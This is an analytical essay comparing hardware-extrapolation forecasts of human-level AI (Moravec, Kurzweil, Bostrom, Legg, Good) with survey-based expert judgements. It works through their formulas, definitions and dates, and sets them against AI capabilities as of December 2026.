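# Comparing hardware-based and judgement-based forecasts of human-level AI

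## The two kinds of forecast and the event they try to date

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. Computer scientists and futurists have forecast its arrival since the 1950s, mostly in one of two ways. Some estimated the computing power of a human brain and worked out when a machine of that power would become affordable. Others, usually AI researchers, chose a date that seemed right given how fast the field was moving. Whether the hardware-based dates came closer than the judgement-based ones depends partly on what the forecasters meant by human-level AI, because their definitions differed. In December 2026, people still disagree about whether it exists.

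### Two ways to reach a date

A hardware-based forecast derives its date from a trend in computing power and an estimate of how much power human-level AI needs. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, that $1,000 buys 10¹³ operations per second today, and that this amount doubles every two years. The machine falls short by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, so a brain-equivalent computer should cost $1,000 in about twenty years. In general:

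arrival year = current year + doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed affordable now)

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made a forecast of this type in 2009. He expected a brain-equivalent computer to cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years, or between 2029 and 2039, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

The method is attractive because a critic can check each number separately. But the formula gives a date for hardware. To get a date for AI, the forecaster has to assume that the right programs will be ready by then or add some years for a software lag, and Muehlhauser thought that every such allowance he had seen was based on intuition. He also found that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. With a two-year doubling time, each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by more than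 six years.

A judgement-based forecast comes from a person's or panel's overall sense of progress, without an explicit calculation. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The researchers did not have to explain their answers, which when combined gave an even chance by 2047. A researcher answering this way can take account of things that have no trend line, such as a promising idea or a stubborn obstacle. But nobody can say afterwards which part of the reasoning failed, or even what the reasoning was. Muehlhauser noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their argument, their date rarely moved.

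The two kinds of forecast overlap. A hardware forecast with a guessed software lag is partly a judgement, and Muehlhauser suspected that many surveyed experts had already been influenced by the well-known hardware extrapolations of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### The computing terms

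Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, or into running the finished system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Total compute is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A machine that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days does about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Estimates for the brain are usually speeds, while figures for training are totals, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long the brain spends learning. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, describes a future training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as about 1,000 times GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

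Older forecasts often express computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, move data or compare two values, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP per second.

Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hardware forecasters usually need a different measure, price-performance, which is how much computing speed a fixed sum of money buys. People use "Moore's law" for both because the two rose together for a long time, but they can grow at different rates. Neither covers changes in how much people are willing to spend, which have turned out to be large. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute for leading models grows more than fourfold a year. It attributes a factor of 2.5 to higher spending and the rest to better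 chips and better adaptation of chips to AI.

Forecasts also differ in form, with some naming a single year and others giving a probability distribution over many years. The 2023 survey's combined distribution gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The year at which a distribution reaches 50% is its median, and people often quote it as though it were the whole forecast. If the event happens in 2030, a forecaster who said only "2047" is off by 17 years. One who gave the full distribution had put the chance of arrival by 2030 between 10% and 50%, and deserves some credit for that. A distribution can also be scored before its median year, because it assigns a probability to the event not having happened yet.

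### What counts as human-level

The most common term in surveys is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which has had at least two meanings. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser tried to make this precise by requiring a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Very few forecasters had been this exact. He pointed out that someone worried about jobs, or about losing control of AI, would sensibly choose different numbers and so forecast a different event.

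Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition of HLMI, under which it exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, such as wiring a house, as well as thinking. They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

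The same survey included a second version of the question, about full automation of labour. This requires every occupation to be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were again told to exclude jury-like work and ignore adoption. The two dates were 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

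| Question in the 2023 survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task (HLMI) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines do every occupation (full automation of labour) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Both groups came from the same pool of published AI researchers, surveyed in the same three weeks. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap, and they also found one of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They did note that only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also noted that the labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the job that is hardest to automate may well lead respondents to give a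 later date, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, offer a tidier explanation, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That misreads the question, which told respondents to ignore adoption, though some may have ignored the instruction. The distinction between capability and deployment is still useful, because an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

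Even the form of the answer changed the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and asked others for the probability that it would arrive by given years. The median forecast was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Anyone comparing forecasts that differ by ten or twenty years therefore has to check that the forecasters were answering the same question.

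Hardware forecasters have often preferred a different milestone, the Turing test. In Alan Turing's version, from 1950, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Fooling a member of the public for a few minutes is easier than passing a strict test, which would give expert judges hours with each candidate and let them probe whatever they liked. Both tests measure conversational ability, so a machine could pass either without being able to hold down a job.

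Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is closer to the ordinary meaning of human-level AI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. To check a system, Legg would first require it to pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its details would then look for a weak point, and the system would pass only if they found none after months of searching. Neither the definition nor the test includes physical labour.

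### What AI systems can do in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

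The case for taking them seriously is strongest in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers, which confirmed every step was valid. Very few people could have contributed to such a result, so "human-level" is already too low a description for this kind of task.

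Models are also strong on tasks they have not studied. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations in life.

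The systems fall short on ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on technical tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading models in September 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours. The drop is steep partly because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a twenty-step job about 12% of the time; at 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Most professional jobs are harder still for these systems because they run for weeks, involve other people and often have no clear criterion of success. 80,000 Hours thinks this is enough to explain why AI still can't do most jobs, even without legal barriers or slow adoption.

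Direct trials on paid work give a similar result. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, which take a professional a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached an acceptance rate of 16.1%, up from 2.5% for the best system in October 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure is probably higher now, but they still seem to fall short of human professionals. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

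AI research falls between mathematics and office work, because researchers can check some results quickly and others hardly at all. In its 2026 evaluation summary, METR rates Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but judges it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model can fully automate AI research. Models are probably uneven in this way because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is cheap in mathematics and programming but slow and expensive where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Robotics is also advancing fast but lags behind these areas, according to 80,000 Hours.

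Some people set a lower bar for AGI and think it has already been met. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because one could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, a system can be general without being very good, as early chatbots were, or superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He said this in September, and the Riemann proof makes his position harder to hold. The proof does not address Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data.

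Among the definitions, the evidence is weakest for those based on the Turing test. *Are Current Large Language Models Already AGI?*, a brief summary of the scholarly debate, reports that GPT-4.5, an older model, passed Turing tests at the University of California San Diego in 2025, but there seems to be no well-documented strict Turing test of a current model.

| Definition | What a machine must do | Position in December 2026 |
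|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Met |
| Turing test, ordinary form | Pass for a person in text conversation | Met in 2025 |
| Turing test, strict form | Do so for hours against expert judges | Possibly within reach; no decisive trial |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Handle the cognitive tasks most people perform | Nearly met on short, well-defined tasks; unmet by Legg's own test, since weak points are easy to find |
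| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Do most professions as well as a typical person | Unmet |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Do every task better and more cheaply | Unmet |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | Unmet |

### Three readings of the arrival date

Human-level AI has no agreed date yet, so it is fairest to score every forecast several times, assuming a different arrival date each time. Three dates cover most of what informed people now believe.

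On one reading, human-level AI has in effect arrived, and the date is 2026. This reading depends on giving a lot of weight to breadth and to feats like the Riemann proof, and on treating unreliability on long jobs as a defect in human-level AI rather than as evidence that it hasn't arrived. Whether to accept this reading is mainly a question of definition, because someone could accept every result above and still reject it. The table suggests that under most definitions they would.

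Another reading puts arrival around 2030. On this reading, AI still lacks reliability over long and messy work, but will gain it within a few years on current trends. 80,000 Hours extrapolates METR's 80% measure to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later, and expects a general "digital worker" for most remote jobs by the early 2030s. It gives rough odds of 40% that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% that it gets there more slowly but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. Legg's forecast of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 also fits this reading.

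The last reading is 2060. On this reading, models become very good at tasks with checkable answers but stay poor at the rest, while the growth in compute that has driven progress runs into limits on chip-making and electricity around the end of the decade. 80,000 Hours treats this as a real possibility, in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. The year is somewhat arbitrary, but it was the median forecast for HLMI in the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, before the field came to expect it much sooner. It also suits a reader who uses the survey's full definition, which includes physical work, and expects robots to take a long time.

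The choice can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster said 2035 and another said 2050. If human-level AI arrived in 2026, their errors are 9 and 24 years, and if it arrives in 2030, they are 5 and 20, so the earlier forecast is closer in both cases. If it arrives in 2060, the errors are 25 and 10, and the later forecast is closer. The ranking reverses at the midpoint between the two dates, in the middle of 2042.

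## What the hardware-based forecasts said

Most hardware-based forecasters put different numbers into the same short formula. The version in the previous section had a requirement and a trend but no budget or software lag. With those added, it becomes:

arrival year = t + d × log₂(R ÷ (B × p)) + L

Here t is the year the forecaster is writing, and p is the computing speed one dollar buys in that year. R is brain-equivalent compute, B is the budget at which someone would think an AI worth building, d is the number of years price-performance takes to double, and L is the software lag. The terms before L give the year the hardware becomes affordable.

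The forecast date depends on the logarithm of R, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still miss by only a few years. A tenfold error in R shifts the forecast by about 3.3 doublings.

| Error in the requirement | Shift if price-performance doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
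| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 19.9 years | 26.6 years |

The same figures apply to the budget. If one forecaster expects the first AI to run on a $10 million machine and another expects a $1,000 machine, an 18-month doubling time puts their dates about 20 years apart, even if they agree about the brain and the hardware trend. Much of the confusion about past forecasts comes from this choice of budget. Each year of lag, by contrast, adds a full year to the date.

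### Moravec's 1998 calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the fullest calculation of this kind. He started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists knew roughly what it does and roboticists had written programs that do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

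1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS, so if the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the two figures agree. This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If Moravec's estimate from the retina had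 been 3 billion MIPS, the fraction needed would have been a thousandth, which would have sounded about as plausible.

Other methods gave very different figures. In a comment the journal printed alongside the essay, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, compared the brain and retina by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies only 1 million to 10 million MIPS. By these numbers Moravec's figure was 10 to 100 times too large, though Sandberg wrote that it was too small. He also counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones of the same total size. With an 18-month doubling time, computers would reach the highest of these estimates 20 years after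 the lowest.

Moravec chose a budget of $1,000. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and he expected their successors to exceed it ten years later. But he saw no reason for anyone to use such a machine to do what a person could do when physicists needed it for simulations. Another commenter, David Villa, replied that someone might want to prove it was possible, and that a slightly larger investment might produce a machine smarter than people, which could lead to cheap and very powerful ones. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off. His $1,000 was therefore a guess about what funders would want. A budget of $10 million would have brought the hardware date forward by 13 to 20 years, given the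 doubling times he believed had held recently.

The trend came from a table of computers going back to mechanical calculators. Its last entry, a 1997 Gateway PC, gave about 119 MIPS per $1,000, and reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price takes 19.7 doublings. Moravec thought the doubling time had been two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months by the late 1990s. Extended from 1997, those rates give 2036, 2027 and 2017 respectively. He forecast the 2020s, with the hardware in home computers before 2030, which implies an average doubling time of 14 to 20 months. He said this followed from "the present rate", but it implies slower growth than the 12-month doubling time he had just reported.

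Moravec expected software to cause little delay, based on the history of AI research. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers worked with machines of about 1 MIPS, because the money they spent on each computer fell as fast as computers got cheaper. After 1990 the power available to a typical project doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. He concluded that computing power determined how fast AI progressed. The economist Robin Hanson objected that many researchers had long avoided these problems because they thought computing speed limited progress on them. They had worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knows, where a faster computer might not help much. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's logic, funders should sack most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

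Moravec built a small model of the trade-off between researchers and hardware. In it, a thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS machine, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, so AI arrives in year 20. If the funders sack all but ten researchers and spend the savings on hardware, the machines are powerful enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model left out how much trial and error AI would take, which determines how far software lags behind hardware. Moravec had no estimate of this, so although he calculated his hardware date, he relied on judgement in believing that the programs would keep up.

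### What Moravec predicted, and when

Moravec's 1998 essay gives more than one date for AI. It puts the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In his reply to Villa, Moravec spoke of working towards "AI around 2020", while in the main text he expected machines to match even people's strongest skills, such as movement and social interaction, within half a century, or by about 2048. His other writings, which go back to the 1970s, give more dates.

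In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow. He based one estimate on the visual system and another on the assumption that the brain's 40 billion neurons could each switch 1,000 times a second. He expected the cost of computing to fall 100-fold in five years, as cheap processors went into cars and washing machines, and then tenfold in the next five. On those assumptions, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in about ten years. He thought human equivalence itself might come by the next decade, but it did not.

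Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, left out the 100-fold drop and assumed that the price of computing would fall steadily, tenfold every five years. That put a human-equivalent computer at $10 million by the start of the 21st century. He also forecast a date for AI itself, by analogy with evolution. The steps from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people each took about 300 million years. He thought technology was taking about 30 years over each comparable step, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. One more step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010".

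The year 2010 also appears in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, but people disagree about what he meant by it. In a 2021 dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the book's forecast as strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this was probably a misreading. He pointed to a passage he thought was the source, in which Moravec says that a humanlike computer needs 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec projects that, if the trend continues, a $10 million supercomputer will reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer will reach it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec was forecasting large effects from AI in something like 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. Others found a passage about human equivalence in 40 years (2028), but they disagreed about whether it meant intelligent machines or only the computing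 power. One of them also reported that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years (by 2038).

The passage about the two machines resolves most of this disagreement. A $10 million budget is 10,000 times a $1,000 one, and at Moravec's usual rate of tenfold every five years, hardware takes 20 years to make up that difference. So 2010 and 2030 are the same hardware forecast at two budgets. No passage that either side cited puts AI itself in 2010. Yudkowsky's reading works only if AI arrives as soon as the richest buyers can afford the hardware, and ten years after the book Moravec argued explicitly that it would not. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 machine of the required power by about 2020 or 2030, which also supports the later date. The book's 2030 forecast was for a $1,000 machine, but at the same rate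 a $10,000 machine would come in about 2025, in the middle of the range he recalled. It remains unclear how much time, if any, Moravec meant to allow in 1988 between the hardware and the AI.

The error matters because others have copied it. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, gives Moravec's 1988 prediction as 2010 and cites Yudkowsky's dialogue rather than the book. Anyone scoring Moravec from that list would record a miss of at least 16 years for a prediction he does not seem to have made in the book, although he did make it in 1978.

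Moravec changed his estimate of the brain's computing power in his next book, *Robot*. *Mind Children* had scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons, which gave 10 million MIPS. *Robot* scaled up by volume, which gave 100 million MIPS, the same figure as in the 1998 essay. A tenfold increase should have delayed the hardware date by about five years, but computers had improved faster in the 1990s than he had assumed, so the date moved slightly earlier. He now described four decades of robot development that would loosely retrace vertebrate evolution. In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine version of the argument, he expected robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He expected the hardware in the 2020s, which left 10 to 20 years for the rest of the work.

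The "2010 to 2040" window that some people attribute to Moravec probably comes from these forecasts. The 2010 date refers to either the $10 million supercomputer in *Mind Children* or the lizard-like robot in the later work, and 2040 refers to the humanlike robot. On either reading, the window doesn't express his uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, so it would be a mistake to score it as if it did. The fairest dates to hold him to are 2030 for $1,000 hardware and 2028 to 2038 for AI from the 1988 book, and the 2020s and 2040 for the same two milestones from the later work. By 2009 he had moved the hardware date back again and expected the $1,000 machine between 2029 and 2039.

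### Good's guesses

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing, often appears among the hardware forecasters, though he based his dates on little hardware evidence. In a separate study of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) traced four of his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In 1970 he gave the date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Some later writers give this last forecast as 1993 plus or minus ten years, but both ranges ended by 2004.

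Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) came closest to a hardware argument. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate such a machine and ask it to design a better and cheaper one. He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned about the cost from the number of neurons in the brain, but he called the date a guess and did not derive it from a trend.

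Good's 1970 forecast, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, looks similar. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive, and referred to an earlier argument that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. The sequence of generations is about hardware, but it isn't a calculation from the brain's computing power. By the definitions used here, Good's forecasts are mostly judgement-based. They also concern a harder event than human-level AI, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.

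Moravec's forecasts were much more typical of later hardware forecasting. Muehlhauser reports that a search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's.

### Kurzweil and the Long Bet

Ray Kurzweil used Moravec's method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In a 2001 essay on what he called the law of accelerating returns, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If one of his calculations is equivalent to one of Moravec's instructions, that is 200 times Moravec's requirement. He still expected a $1,000 machine of this power in about 2023, because he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking.

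*Timeline of AI timelines* gives Kurzweil's 2001 forecast as "2023, 2049, 2059". In his essay, all three are dates for hardware, though the list can look like three guesses at when AI will arrive. Kurzweil forecast that a machine with the computing power of all human brains combined would cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He made it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the later book he expected personal computers to have the necessary hardware by about 2020. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. Improving brain scans would let researchers work out how each region operates and copy its methods, and they would have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He therefore allowed about nine years between having the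 hardware and passing the Turing test, and he gave a reason for the gap, which is more than most of the other forecasters did. But his reason depends on a prediction about how fast neuroscience will advance, and the trend in computer prices is not evidence for that prediction.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him. Kapor's side of the wager, the first on the Long Bets website, is that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity associated with the winner. Because the two men expected to argue about what counts as passing, they wrote detailed rules:

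- Three human judges each interview four candidates by text, one of them the computer and the other three people. Each interview lasts two hours, so the judges spend 24 hours on interviews between them.
- The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

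The computer must meet both conditions, which makes this a strict Turing test. The bet remains open in December 2026. Its result will show clearly whether Kurzweil's date was right for this one event, but Kapor might win only because the best models of 2029 still have some conversational habit that identifies them as machines after an hour.

### Vinge, Bostrom and Solomonoff

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a looser forecast in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he did not calculate a date from an estimate of the brain's computing power or a budget.

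Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He assumed that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The best computer of the day did 1.5 × 10¹², so with speeds doubling every 12 to 18 months, the hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2022. The range begins as early as 2004 because he started from a top supercomputer, whereas Moravec had used a $1,000 machine. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast for $94 million, and Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a modest gain in the short term.

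Some forecasters treated the software as the main uncertainty. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the path to AI into milestones. The first one not yet reached was a general theory of problem-solving, which he expected between 1986 and 2035. He gave a single year, 2005, for the hardware needed at one of the later milestones, and a price of about $100,000. A summary published with the essay puts his range for AGI at about 2022 to 2076, a 54-year spread that comes nearly all from uncertainty about how long the theory would take.

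### Legg's distributions

In December 2009, Shane Legg reviewed a prediction he had been making for about ten years, that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over the previous half century. He expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He noted that a PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ FLOP per second.

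Legg then concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and he looked chiefly to neuroscience and machine learning for them. More computing power would help with the search and would make less efficient algorithms usable. In terms of the formula, Legg thought that the hardware part was more or less complete and that only L remained, and for L he relied on his sense of how the research was going. He belongs with the hardware forecasters because he reasoned from the trend, but he is hard to classify because he did not derive his date from it.

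Legg thought 2025 was the most likely single year, but his expected value was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, said that if other people with similar knowledge disagreed, Legg should explain why before putting 90% on an 18-year range. Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that the ones he had asked mostly shared his estimate. He conceded that he had probably asked an unrepresentative group.

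Two years later he gave two versions of the forecast. On 31 December 2011 he left it unchanged, describing it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution rises quickly to a peak and has a longer tail on the late side. In an interview the same year he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. People often quote the two together, but they don't match. If one measures the log-normal distribution from the end of 2011, its mean and mode fix the rest of it:

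| Chance of having arrived | Year implied by the log-normal forecast | Year given in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2027 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2050 |

The medians are a year apart, but the interview forecast has a much wider range, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2050 compared with less than 1% in the log-normal forecast. This difference will matter little to Legg's reputation if human-level AI arrives around 2030, but if it doesn't arrive until 2060, the log-normal forecast will look badly overconfident and the interview forecast only mildly unlucky. Fourteen years later, Legg gave an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, leaving the middle of his forecast unchanged.

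### The forecasts side by side

The forecasts are for different events as well as different dates. Moravec and Kurzweil each gave one date for affordable hardware and a later one for human-level AI. Good, Vinge and Bostrom were forecasting machines more intelligent than people, so their dates should be somewhat later than the ones they would have given for human-level AI.

| Forecaster | Year made | Date or range | Event | Stated method |
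|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | Machine able to design better machines | Guess; only the cost reasoned from neurons |
| Good | 1970 | About 1994 ± 10 years (also quoted as 1993 ± 10) | Ultraintelligent machine | No calculation known |
| Moravec | 1976, revised 1978 | About ten years later | Human-equivalent computing for $1 million | Vision and neuron estimates, price trend |
| Moravec | 1978 | 2010 | "Truly smart machines" | Analogy with the pace of evolution |
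| Solomonoff | 1985 | About 2022–2076 | AGI | Series of theoretical milestones, with a hardware cost estimate |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | 1988 | Before 2010; by 2030 | Human-equivalent hardware for $10 million; for $1,000 | Retina scaled up by neuron count, price trend |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Hardware trend, no explicit calculation |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | Human-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | Retina scaled up by volume, price trend |
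| Moravec, also in *Robot* | About 1999 | 2040 | Mobile robot with human intellectual abilities | Hardware trend and stages of robot development |
| Bostrom | 1998 | By about 2033 | Superintelligence | Range of brain estimates, supercomputer trend |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | Human-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | Count of neural connections, accelerating price trend |
| Kurzweil | 1999; bet made in 2002 | By 2029 | Passing the Turing test (strict form in the bet) | Hardware trend plus reverse-engineering of the brain |
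| Legg | 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Roughly human-level AGI | Hardware judged sufficient; personal estimate for algorithms |
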